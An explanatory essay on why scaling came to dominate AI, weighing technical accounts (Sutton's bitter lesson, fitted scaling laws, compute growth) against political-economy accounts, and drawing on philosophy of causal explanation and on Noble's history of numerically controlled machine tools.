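# Why scaling came to dominate AI: technical and political-economy explanations and how they are tested

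## What scaling is, and the two accounts of why it won

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means improving a system by making its model larger, training it on more data and using more computing power, while leaving the basic method mostly unchanged. Since about 2012, most of the field's advances have come this way, and scaling has displaced approaches that many researchers had long thought more promising. Hardly anyone disputes that scaling won, but people disagree about why. Some attribute its success to its results, others to the firms and investors who paid for it.

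### Networks, training and compute

The systems in question are neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. *Scaling up* (Veronika Samborska, Our World in Data, 2025) compares them to knobs. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

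Training sets a network's parameters automatically, starting from random values. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes and moves on to more examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image network, whose first layers may learn to detect edges and deeper layers to detect faces, although no programmer wrote a rule for either.

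Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, across an enormous collection of documents. According to Our World in Data, GPT-4 (2023) trained on almost 13 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times the text of the English Wikipedia. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

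Loss is the number that training reduces. For a language model it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long stretch of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08. At one in two the loss would be 0.69. No predictor of real text can reach a loss of zero, because that would require complete certainty about every next token, and most sentences can continue in more than one way.

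Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model, often counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Two of the six run the network forwards (one multiplication, one addition), and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameters. By this rule, GPT-3 needed about 10^12 operations for each token. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Training compute of frontier AI models*, estimates the model's total at 3 × 10^23, which implies roughly 300 billion tokens. Model size, data and compute tend to rise together because doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the number of operations.

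### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts how a model's loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. For compute, a common form is

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−α)

where

- C is the compute that goes into training, and L(C) is the loss of the resulting model;
- L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain however large C became;
- a is a positive constant that sets the height of the curve and depends on the data and on the units of C;
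- α (alpha) is the exponent, which sets how fast the curve falls.

The second term, aC^(−α), is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted curves of this shape to models of images, video and mathematics problems. They interpreted L∞ as an estimate of the randomness in the data, and the reducible loss as an estimate of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This interpretation assumes that a large enough network with unlimited data could match the true probabilities exactly.

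The formula assumes that the developer divides the compute sensibly between model size and data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work of deep-learning theory, describes the two ways to get this wrong. If the model is too small for its data, it cannot represent what it could learn from the extra data. If it is too large, training barely changes some of its parameters.

Suppose that α is 0.05, close to the value that Kaplan and colleagues found for language models. Multiplying the compute by k then multiplies the reducible loss by k^(−0.05). Ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.05), or about 89%, of the reducible loss. To halve the reducible loss, k^(−0.05) must equal one half, so k must be 2^20, or about a million times the compute.

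The exponent matters a great deal. The other two columns below use exponents that Henighan and colleagues fitted to small images, 0.10 for those of 32 by 32 pixels and 0.19 for those of 8 by 8.

| Compute multiplied by | Reducible loss left, α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 79% | 65% |
| 100 | 79% | 63% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 40% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 25% | 7% |

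For language, the first column is only an illustration. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their exponent to the whole loss, with no floor in the equation. Henighan and colleagues also left out the floor for language, because they could not get a usable estimate of it even from the largest models of the time, and their exponent was 0.048. If the floor is well above zero, the reducible part shrinks faster than the whole loss, so its exponent is larger than 0.05 and halving it takes less than a million times the compute.

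Loss is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to classify pictures, accuracy kept improving with size even where the original loss had nearly reached its floor. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and only in larger models. Small language models failed at three-digit addition while larger ones did it easily, though some researchers think the jump seems sudden because of how testers score the answers. A small drop in loss may therefore come with a large change in what a model can do, or with very little change, and the formula doesn't predict which.

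Despite the name, a scaling law is a regularity fitted to data, not a law of physics. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that "we still do not know" why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. They are optimistic, and point out that scientists also found the laws of Kepler and Boyle by measurement before they could explain them. For now, the only support for the curve is the data. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the top of their range, but they noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Extending the line to a model a thousand times larger is therefore a forecast, though perhaps a good one.

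### How fast compute has grown

In 2012 three researchers from the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet Challenge, a contest in recognising what photographs show. AlexNet ran on two Nvidia graphics chips in a student's bedroom, according to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *AI's Scale* (2026). The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, which are far more powerful than the chips AlexNet used.

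Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024, a range that summarizes several estimates. For "notable" models (highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used), the central estimate is a factor of 4.1 a year, with a 90% interval from 3.7 to 4.6. Compute for models that ranked among the ten largest at their release grew faster over the whole period, by a factor of 5.3 a year, but its growth slowed to about 4.2 after 2018. Epoch AI is unsure why, but one possibility is that early experiments used much less hardware than was available, so growth was easy until researchers caught up. The post-2018 figure also depends somewhat on which models are included, and falls to 3.3 if two game-playing systems from the AlphaGo family are counted.

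Comparing individual models gives a rough check on the growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations, about 67 times its figure for GPT-3, from May 2020. This is growth of around 4.5 times a year. For the largest language models, Epoch AI reports growth of five times a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold by November 2026. At four to five times a year, the million-fold increase in the worked example takes between eight and a half and ten years.

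Cheaper chips account for only part of the growth in compute. Since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, while the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these rates come close to the fivefold annual growth in compute. Another Epoch AI page, *Data on AI Models* (2025), attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending. Any explanation of scaling therefore has to cover why people kept paying more.

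By late 2026, the systems built with this spending could do original mathematics at the highest level. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs. Anthropic's current public model, Claude Fable 5.2, is sold for coding and office work as well as science.

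According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems have improved since January 2025 increasingly through post-training and through computing for longer before they answer, although more compute in pretraining still helps. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps, appeared in September 2024; models without this feature gained 6 points a year. The newer techniques also use a great deal of compute, but whether they count as scaling depends on how much change in method the definition allows.

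### The two accounts

On the technical-evolution account, scaling dominates because researchers tried many methods and kept the one that performed best. For decades, few researchers worked on neural networks. Most of the field preferred symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to knowledge that people have written down, and other statistical methods often beat the small networks of the time. Then large labelled datasets and fast graphics chips became available, and AlexNet won its contest with an error rate 40% below that of the best conventional rival. This success drew more researchers to neural networks. They built larger ones, and the improved results attracted funding. Supporters of this account can grant that companies want profit and prestige, since both are good reasons to back whatever works. The best-known statement of the view is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *The Bitter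 Lesson* (2019), which credits the falling cost of computation with the long-run success of general methods. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, has said of the early failures that "it was mainly a question of scale", and his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a similar history. Samborska's article for Our World in Data presents the account to general readers.

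The political-economy account holds that scaling dominates because of who owned the money, chips and data, and what those owners wanted or believed. A method that improves with size favours whoever can afford to build the largest models. A handful of technology firms already had the data centres, user data and cash, and scaling turned these into a lead that universities and small companies could not match. The firms hired the researchers and bought the chips, and investors backed the approach that promised a defensible market position. Other approaches got fewer researchers, fewer chips and less investment, so they never competed with scaling on equal terms. People who hold this view can accept that larger models perform better, but they deny that performance alone explains why so much went into scaling and so little into the alternatives. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging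 service Signal and a former Google employee, has argued along these lines, as have the media scholars Dieuwertje Luitse and Wiebke Denkena and the political economist Nick Srnicek. The journalist Karen Hao, in a book about OpenAI, puts more weight on the convictions of the people in charge.

Many authors draw on both accounts. MacKenzie traces the drive for scale partly to AlexNet and the lesson that networks improve with more compute, which is the technical account. He also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the founders' almost "religious" belief that the gains would continue, and treats the 2020 scaling-law measurements as the firm's check on a belief it already held. He adds a commercial motive for the continued spending, the widespread sense that AI is a winner-takes-all business in which even a slightly better model could bring a near-monopoly. MacKenzie does not try to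 estimate how much each factor contributed.

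## Four questions about dominance, and what counts as a cause

"Why did scaling win?" can mean any of four things:

1. Why did large neural networks beat other methods?
2. Why did firms keep enlarging them?
3. Why did research on alternatives shrink?
4. Why did investment continue even as each further gain cost more than the last?

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. AlexNet's victory in 2012 is evidence about which method was best at recognising photographs, but it was trained on two graphics chips, so it does not explain why companies later filled whole data centres with them. A firm could believe that larger networks work better and still stop at the most profitable size. Even when one method succeeds, researchers can keep working on weaker ones as insurance, or for the problems they suit. The scaling law predicts how much a given amount of compute will reduce loss,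 but not whether anyone will pay for that compute. That depends on what a slightly better model is worth to customers, what rivals are doing and what investors expect.

Some of the disagreement between the two accounts comes from treating these questions as one. People who cite test results are usually explaining why neural networks beat other methods, while people who cite the cash and data centres of large firms are usually explaining why the networks kept growing. Both can be right. The accounts conflict when they address the same question, such as why the alternatives declined. One side holds that researchers left because the methods had failed, while the other holds that the methods failed because they had lost researchers and money.

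### Contrasts and counterfactuals

The philosopher Petri Ylikoski offers a way to keep such questions apart. In *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation* (2001), he argues that explaining an event means answering a contrastive question, which asks why one thing happened rather than another. The two outcomes must exclude each other, and the explanation must identify what made the difference between them.

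One of his examples, which he takes from Germund Hesslow, is a barn that catches fire. Someone who asks why this barn burned when similar barns did not should look for something unusual about it, perhaps old wiring. Someone who asks why it burned on Tuesday rather than a month earlier should look for something that changed, such as the weather, because the wiring was there all along. Similarly, the idea of training layered networks helps to explain why AlexNet, a neural network, rather than a conventional program won in 2012. It can't explain why the win came in 2012 rather than 1992, because the idea already existed in 1992, whereas the large labelled datasets and fast graphics chips did not.

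An outcome depends counterfactually on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. This is the usual test of what made the difference, but it fails when there is a backup. Suppose one arsonist sets fire to a barn while another waits nearby, ready to do it if the first loses his nerve. The barn would have burned without the first arsonist, but he still caused the fire. Ylikoski therefore also asks for the mechanism, the chain of events that led to this outcome rather than another. Similarly, if OpenAI had not trained GPT-3, a rival company might have trained something like it a year or two later. OpenAI would still be the cause of the model that appeared in 2020.

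A cause can affect when a method prevails (its timing) or which method prevails (its direction). The video game market paid for the development of graphics chips, so it probably made neural networks succeed sooner. It is harder to say whether it also changed the direction. That depends on whether other cheap hardware would have come along, and whether a rival method would by then have been too well established to displace (a case of path dependence).

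Causes that sound equally large can have very different effects on timing. Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range. Halving everyone's compute once, without changing the growth rate, would delay each later level of compute by about five and a half months. Slowing growth to a doubling each year would increase the time needed for a million-fold increase from about nine years to about twenty.

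Researchers can't rerun the history of AI without Nvidia, so they compare cases instead. Ylikoski discusses two brothers, John and Tom. John has paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, while Tom never had syphilis and is healthy. On Ylikoski's reading, Tom's health matters only as a stand-in for what would have happened to John without syphilis, so the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the brothers are otherwise alike. Syphilis explains why John got paresis and Tom didn't. But most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis, so it doesn't explain why John got it when another person with untreated syphilis didn't. Similarly, wealth may explain why a technology firm trained a giant model when a university didn't, but it wouldn't explain why one rich firm did so years before another.

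### When a benefit is also a cause

A functional explanation says that something exists or persists because it benefits someone. Many political-economy arguments take this form, explaining the persistence of scaling by the protection it gives large firms from competition. But a benefit is an effect, and many effects don't explain why their causes exist. For example, Ylikoski notes that noses hold up spectacles, but that is not why people have noses.

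The philosophers G. A. Cohen and Jon Elster argued for years about when it is legitimate to explain something by its effects, which is called functional explanation. Both belonged to analytical Marxism, a movement that restated Marx's theories with the tools of modern philosophy and social science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022) notes that people often date the movement from Cohen's 1978 book on Marx's theory of history. Cohen argued that this theory needs functional explanation because it explains a society's economic arrangements by how well they help its productive powers to grow. A later effect cannot produce an earlier cause, so Cohen reformulated the claim to say that an arrangement's prior tendency to have the effect explains the arrangement. The corresponding claim about AI would be that large models came about partly because they were always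 going to shut out small competitors.

Cohen also held that evidence can support such a claim before anyone knows the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin had good reason to think that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, even though these naturalists could not explain how the benefit had produced the bones.

Elster disagreed, most prominently in *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982). *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012), a post on a personal philosophy blog, sets out three claims that Elster distinguished. The weak claim is that institutions often benefit a dominant group in ways that nobody intended or noticed, which hardly anyone would deny. The main claim adds that the benefit explains why the institution exists, and the strong claim extends this to every institution. Elster accepted only the weak claim. He argued that natural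 selection connects a biological trait's benefits to its survival, but social science has no equivalent general mechanism. The blogger objects that Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett have proposed one, in which ideas and habits ("memes") compete to be copied. Even so, applying it here would require showing that laboratories copied scaling because it benefited large firms.

Elster's test for a functional explanation has five conditions. A practice X is explained by its effect Y on a group Z only if

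- Y is an effect of X;
- Y is good for Z;
- the people who carry out X do not intend Y;
- the members of Z do not recognise Y, or do not recognise that X causes it;
- Y keeps X going through a causal loop that passes through Z.

Elster's main complaint was that sociologists tend to take the last condition for granted. In the case of scaling, X is the training of ever-larger models, Y is the high cost of entering the market, and Z is the established firms. It is easy to show that large models are expensive and that the expense keeps small firms out. To close the loop, one would also have to show, for example, that weak competition raises profits and that these profits pay for the next model. Elster also warned against adjusting the time scale to save the explanation. If someone treats profits today as proof that scaling serves capital, and losses today as proof that capital is investing in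 a future monopoly, no set of accounts could count against the theory.

Ylikoski accepts the demand for a causal loop but thinks Elster's conditions about intention and recognition are unnecessary. He cites Morris Fiorina's explanation for the growth of the American bureaucracy. Larger agencies give voters more reason to ask their members of Congress for help. Members who provide it win re-election, and because the work takes up their time, they leave more decisions to the agencies. This loop works even if no one in Congress notices it. Ylikoski also objects that Elster is stricter with social scientists than with biologists, who cannot assume that every trait is an adaptation either. The same standard should apply to the technical-evolution account, because "the best method survived" is a claim about selection. It requires that people compared the methods and acted on what they found.

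Elster's example of a filter suggests a mechanism for the political-economy account. Academics apply to the military for money to do research they would have done anyway. The Department of Defense approves some applications and rejects others, and the resulting mix of research suits the military, although no scientist set out to serve it. Investors and research managers could filter AI research in the same way, deciding who gets chips while every researcher sincerely believes in their own method. Ylikoski points out that the department chooses projects by the results it expects. Such a filter therefore depends on the funders' beliefs, and would select the same research even if those beliefs were wrong.

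Selection by funders or test scores is limited to the methods that exist. A fair comparison can therefore show that scaling beat the alternatives researchers developed, but not that it would have beaten every method they might have developed with more time or money. Functional explanations address why something persists, not how it began, so the advantages that large firms now draw from scale cannot explain why three researchers in Toronto entered a contest in 2012.

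### Numerical control and record-playback

An older dispute about factory machines raises most of the same problems. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a history first published in 1984, describes how American engineers automated machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. These machines make many different parts in small batches, so the engineers had to automate them without losing their versatility. They did this by running the machine from a tape and changing the tape for each new part. The hard problem was getting the instructions onto the tape.

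With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape produced copies. General Electric (GE) demonstrated a system in 1947 that was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, as good as the template-following machines then on sale. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked from the drawing, described the part mathematically, calculated the path of the cutting tool, and broke the path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. Noble compares record-playback to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance, and numerical control to the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns that someone had worked out on graph paper and punched into cards.

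GE shelved record-playback, and numerical control became the standard. Noble argues that this happened because managers wanted to take control of production away from skilled machinists and their unions, which numerical control offered and record-playback did not. Much of his evidence comes from interviews with the GE engineers decades later. Earl Troup recalled that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds, the number of cuts and output, and, speaking of management, asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?" Another engineer, Orrin Livingston, said that managers liked being able to write down what they wanted without having to argue. The project also began in the year of a bitter strike at GE's plant in Schenectady, New York. The union won, and the company then set out to regain authority over the shop floor. In Britain, a 1968 study for the Trades Union Congress found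 that machinists kept control of the work, and their old pay scale, only where the machines used record-playback or another form of manual programming.

The other part of Noble's explanation is military money. Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, writes that the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. Early in that period, only one toolmaker was interested enough to invest its own money. Then, in 1955, the Air Force changed its specification for stockpiled machine tools from template-following machines to numerically controlled ones, when the only complete example was in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Air Force paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of the new machines in contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn how to use them. Toolmakers responded quickly because they now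 had a guaranteed customer who cared little about cost.

Noble also reports facts that fit a more ordinary explanation. GE's record-playback system was unfinished, contained about 200 electronic tubes, and struck many visitors as too complex for a workshop. Its errors could build up because recording and playback used the same kind of motor control. GE marketed it only to toolmakers, so the workshops that might have wanted it never heard of it. Record-playback was also limited to what a machinist could do by hand, while the Air Force wanted parts that needed movement along five axes at once. Noble replies that more than 90% of metalworking was within a machinist's abilities, and that more time and money could have solved the technical problems. That may be so, but it was never tested because no one spent the money.

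Would the outcome have been different if managers had not cared about control? According to one of the GE engineers' superiors, the company made no effort to promote record-playback after 1949, once it had accepted a multimillion-dollar order for numerical control equipment. That order alone might have been enough. If so, the managers' remarks about control are evidence that they had a motive, but not that it changed the outcome. A better test would be what employers with difficult unions and no military contracts chose. Robotics provides a partial test. Noble mentions that record-playback dominated that industry until shortly before he wrote. Employers presumably wanted control over robots too, so the wish for control alone can't explain why the two industries chose differently.

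Other critics questioned whether numerical control had the effects that Noble described. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a numerical control company in Michigan, argued that most of the machines were in small workshops, where experienced machinists both planned and carried out the work. Kuttner called this "the opposite of deskilling". The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied that plants with more than 100 employees held 60% of the numerically controlled machines in 1983. But those plants also held 60% of all machine tools, so by then the technology was no more concentrated in large plants than older machines were. Neither figure is evidence of why managers chose it around 1950. Noble had already argued in the 1979 essay that a machine's actual effects often differ from what its designers intended, because workers have some power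 over how it is used.

Historians were divided. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, records warm reviews from Bill Leslie and Carroll Pursell. The labour historian David Brody called Noble's approach dogmatic and saw a gap between the military's plans and industry's. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but complained that Noble neglected chronology and economic explanations. The written record is also incomplete, because the relevant Air Force files had been destroyed before Noble began.

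The case for the Air Force's money as a cause is much stronger than the case for management's wish for control. The evidence includes sums, dates and a purchasing decision that changed what toolmakers built. The money certainly affected the timing. Its effect on direction is less clear, because computers later became cheap enough for small workshops to adopt numerical control without a subsidy. The Air Force may have sped up the adoption of a method that would have won anyway, or it may have ended the period in which record-playback could have become the standard.

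### Trajectories, politics and symmetry

Noble was writing against the view that technology develops by its own logic. The economist Giovanni Dosi gave a careful version of that view in a 1982 article, "Technological Paradigms and Technological Trajectories". Dosi defined a technological paradigm as a shared pattern for solving a certain set of problems with certain scientific principles and materials, and a trajectory as the path of ordinary improvement within the paradigm. Engineers on a trajectory know what counts as progress and rarely consider other options. Dosi thought money and institutions could decide between competing paradigms at the start, but that once a paradigm is established, its trajectory has a momentum of its own. On this view, training layered networks on data would be the paradigm and adding compute would be the trajectory, so the reasons neural networks won could be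 quite different from the reasons firms kept enlarging them.

Researchers in the social shaping of technology give social causes a larger role. Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who has written on the scale of AI, and Judy Wajcman gave the field its name with a 1985 collection that included Noble's essay. They argued that social relations affect the design of a technology as well as how quickly it is adopted. Pasquinelli, Gandini and Alaimo (2024), in *AI at Work*, make a similar distinction within political economy. Some theorists hold that technology develops on its own and that capital then selects the inventions that suit it. Others hold that the organisation of work shapes the design of the machines. A political-economy account of scaling could take either form. Funding decisions would be evidence of selection, but evidence of shaping would have to come from the design of the models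 themselves.

The best-known essay in this tradition is Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), whose title Kean Birch later adapted to ask about political economy. Winner argued that technologies can embody power in two ways. People may choose a design in order to settle a conflict, or a technology may need a particular form of authority to work at all, as the atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command. One of his examples of the first is Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago, which installed new moulding machines in the 1880s during a fight with the union of skilled moulders. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and McCormick abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone. Here the wish for control does explain the choice, because cost and quality both favoured the old method. The case also shows that a motive that gets a technology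 adopted may not be enough to keep it in use.

The symmetry principle requires winners and losers to be explained in the same way. David Bloor proposed it in 1976 for the sociology of science, where it means that true and false beliefs need the same kinds of explanation. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker extended it to technology in 1984. Historians who follow it ask who tested each machine, by what standard, and who paid to improve it. They do not explain a successful machine by saying that it worked and a failed one by pointing to politics or prejudice. Noble criticises Donald Hunt's MIT history on similar grounds, because Hunt wrote that record-playback failed because its method of making tapes was "unsatisfactory", without explaining for whom. Numerical control had serious faults too. Its standard programming language remained unreliable for years, but the Air Force kept paying for the work,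 while GE's record-playback engineers ran out of money.

A symmetrical explanation can include performance among the causes, as long as the historian examines it on both sides. Symmetry therefore need not make all methods look equally good, though some critics worry that it does. For example, a historian who credits AlexNet's victory to its error rate should also ask how much money and hardware the rival programs had. If the historian blames the decline of symbolic AI on a lack of funding, they should explain how neural networks survived decades with very little funding.

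## The technical-evolution account: scaling won because it gave better results

To credit scaling's success to its performance, a historian has to explain how good results turned into dominance. Supporters of the technical-evolution account rarely write out the whole argument, but it needs four premises:

1. AI methods compete on measured results.
2. General methods that can use more compute keep improving as compute gets cheaper, and in time they overtake methods that depend on human knowledge of the problem.
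3. The improvements are regular enough to plan by.
4. Researchers and funders follow results.

If all four claims are true, scaling would probably have won no matter who owned the laboratories. The first claim is the least disputed. Simon and colleagues admit that people found deep learning's training methods "largely through trial and error". Without a theory to rank methods in advance, researchers had to try them and compare the scores.

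### Sutton's four cases

The second premise is the subject of *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton describes a cycle in which researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, the program improves for a while and then stalls, and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes it. He says this happens because the available compute barely changes during a single project, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve the program. A few years later there is much more compute, but the hand-built program is badly suited to using it.

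In chess, most researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, except that programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In the 1970s DARPA, a research agency of the US military, sponsored a contest in speech recognition, and statistical models beat programs that contained expert knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, but neural networks now learn which features to detect.

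The chess case counts against the view that the alternatives lost because too few people worked on them. In Sutton's telling, most researchers favored the knowledge-based approach and it still lost, although the winning program did have special hardware. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was mostly a larger version of TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program that learned by trial, error and reward. Comparing a method with a larger version of itself usually gives better evidence than comparing rival methods, but these two programs played different games and AlphaGo also had a new way of searching.

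Sutton already knew how his cases had turned out when he picked them. A fair test would list every problem on which researchers had tried both approaches, and some of those problems would favour building in human knowledge. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) advises physicists with little data to build known physics into their networks. General methods that use a lot of compute don't always win either. Neural architecture search, in which a computer automatically tries out many network designs, is the kind of method Sutton favours. Yet Gwern Branwen, an early supporter of scaling, concedes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that it wasted compute compared with enlarging a standard network. Supporters can answer that chess, Go, speech and vision were central problems in AI long before anyone knew which approach would win, so Sutton had little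 freedom to choose. That is a good defence of the four cases, but it doesn't show how far the pattern extends.

Sutton's "ultimate reason" for the pattern is the falling price of computation. But cheaper chips account for only part of the growth in compute. With constant spending and chips improving at their recent rate, a million-fold increase would take about 35 years instead of about nine. Sutton's argument explains why a method that can use more compute would win eventually, but not why companies paid to make that happen so much sooner.

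The falling price of computation also needs an explanation. Chips got cheaper because steady demand, including from video game players, led manufacturers to keep investing. A defender of the technical account can reply that these customers had no interest in helping neural networks, and that researchers with rival methods could buy the same chips. A general fall in prices favours one method only if that method makes better use of the extra computation. This reply works well for ordinary processors but less well for graphics chips, which suit some methods far better than others.

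### How much people still design

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton a week later, in March 2019, with *A Better Lesson*. He argued that AI needed as much human ingenuity as ever, but in a different part of the work. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for images. It applies the same small detectors across the whole picture, so it can recognise a cat in any corner. People designed it to do this, and a network that had to learn it would need many times more computation. People also choose the architecture, plan the training and label the pictures. If they leave something out, the network may perform worse. Brooks mentions one that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no human driver would do because stop signs are red. He wanted comparisons to count the total cost of a system, including the design work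 and the electricity.

Sutton's essay had already acknowledged that computer vision kept a few built-in ideas, including convolution. His claim was about the trend away from such ideas, and later evidence partly supports it. GPT-3 learned from ordinary, unlabelled text. Kaplan and colleagues also found that a language model's shape has little effect on its performance if its size stays the same. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

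The choice of network family matters much more. Kaplan and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design used in GPT-3, with an older type called the LSTM. The two did equally well on words near the start of a passage, but the LSTM fell behind on later ones. In 2022 Branwen thought attention, the Transformer's mechanism for relating distant words, might become unnecessary in very large models. He later wrote that simpler networks without attention are still "distinctly inferior" and that nobody uses them in practice. So at least one human design choice still matters at larger scale.

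Sutton doubts that language models are a clear case of his lesson. He told Patel that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since people wrote the text they are trained on. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to replace language models, which he says would be "another instance of the bitter lesson". This makes the lesson hard to refute, because it would count as confirmed whether language models last or are replaced. Elster's warning against adjusting the time scale to save a theory also applies here. In the same interview, Sutton makes a more modest claim, calling the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

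### Measuring the gains

Sutton's examples suggest that more compute helps, but a company deciding whether to build a data centre needs to know how much. Some of the first systematic measurements came from Baidu, a Chinese search company. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took the best available networks for several tasks and trained them on successively larger slices of the data, each about twice the size of the last. At each step they searched for the model size that worked best. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time. In every task the error fell as a power law:

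| Task | Exponent | Error left after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 86% |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | 74% |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 50% |
| Classifying images | 0.309 | 49% |

Changing the design of the network lowered the whole curve but left its slope nearly the same. For example, two quite different networks for predicting words had almost identical exponents. If that holds generally, a better design reduces error once, while adding more data keeps reducing it. Hestness and colleagues wrote that advances in design depend on "unreliable epiphany", and recommended larger datasets and more computation as a lower-risk complement. However, they had compared only a few designs, and all their word-prediction networks predated the Transformer.

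Kaplan and colleagues did the same kind of work for Transformers. Their training text, WebText2, came from 20 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and other users had rated well. They fitted three curves. For model size, they trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion until the networks had nearly stopped improving, and plotted final loss against the number of parameters. For data, they trained one design on smaller and smaller portions of the text, stopping each run when its loss on unseen text stopped falling. For compute, they took the lowest loss that any model had reached with a given amount. On logarithmic axes, each set of points lay close to a straight line, whose slope gave the exponent. Other researchers have since fitted curves for vision, translation, reinforcement learning and recommendation systems, according to *(Mis)Fitting* (2025),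 a survey of these studies.

The best evidence that developers can plan with such curves is a forecast that OpenAI made for GPT-4, a model too expensive to train several times with different settings. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a curve with a floor to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Soon after the main run began, it used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate, which is impressive for such a large extrapolation. However, OpenAI published it only along with the result, so outsiders have to trust the company about the timing.

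Lavie and colleagues write that scaling laws help developers estimate the return on investment in a larger model, although a developer would also need to know what customers will pay. They warn that the exponents depend on how developers prepare the data and train the network, and that the power-law form itself may be partly an artefact of how people fit the curves. The third premise is therefore most likely to hold when a single laboratory extends its own curve with its own methods.

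### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The early curves contained an expensive mistake about how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go to a larger model. In their fit, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. By this fit, a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind's Gopher, announced in 2021, had 280 billion parameters, 60% more than GPT-3, but trained on about the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens.

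Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that two of their own curves contradicted each other. Under their rule, the amount of training text grows so slowly that, by the data curve, the loss can fall only as C^(−0.03), whereas the compute curve predicted C^(−0.05). The curves crossed at about 9 × 10^23 operations, so the rule had to fail by then. They said this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction and described it as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, published four months later, used about a third of that much compute. Hestness and colleagues had also found the opposite pattern, with the best model growing more slowly than the data, though they had looked for the model that best suited a given dataset and had not fixed the compute.

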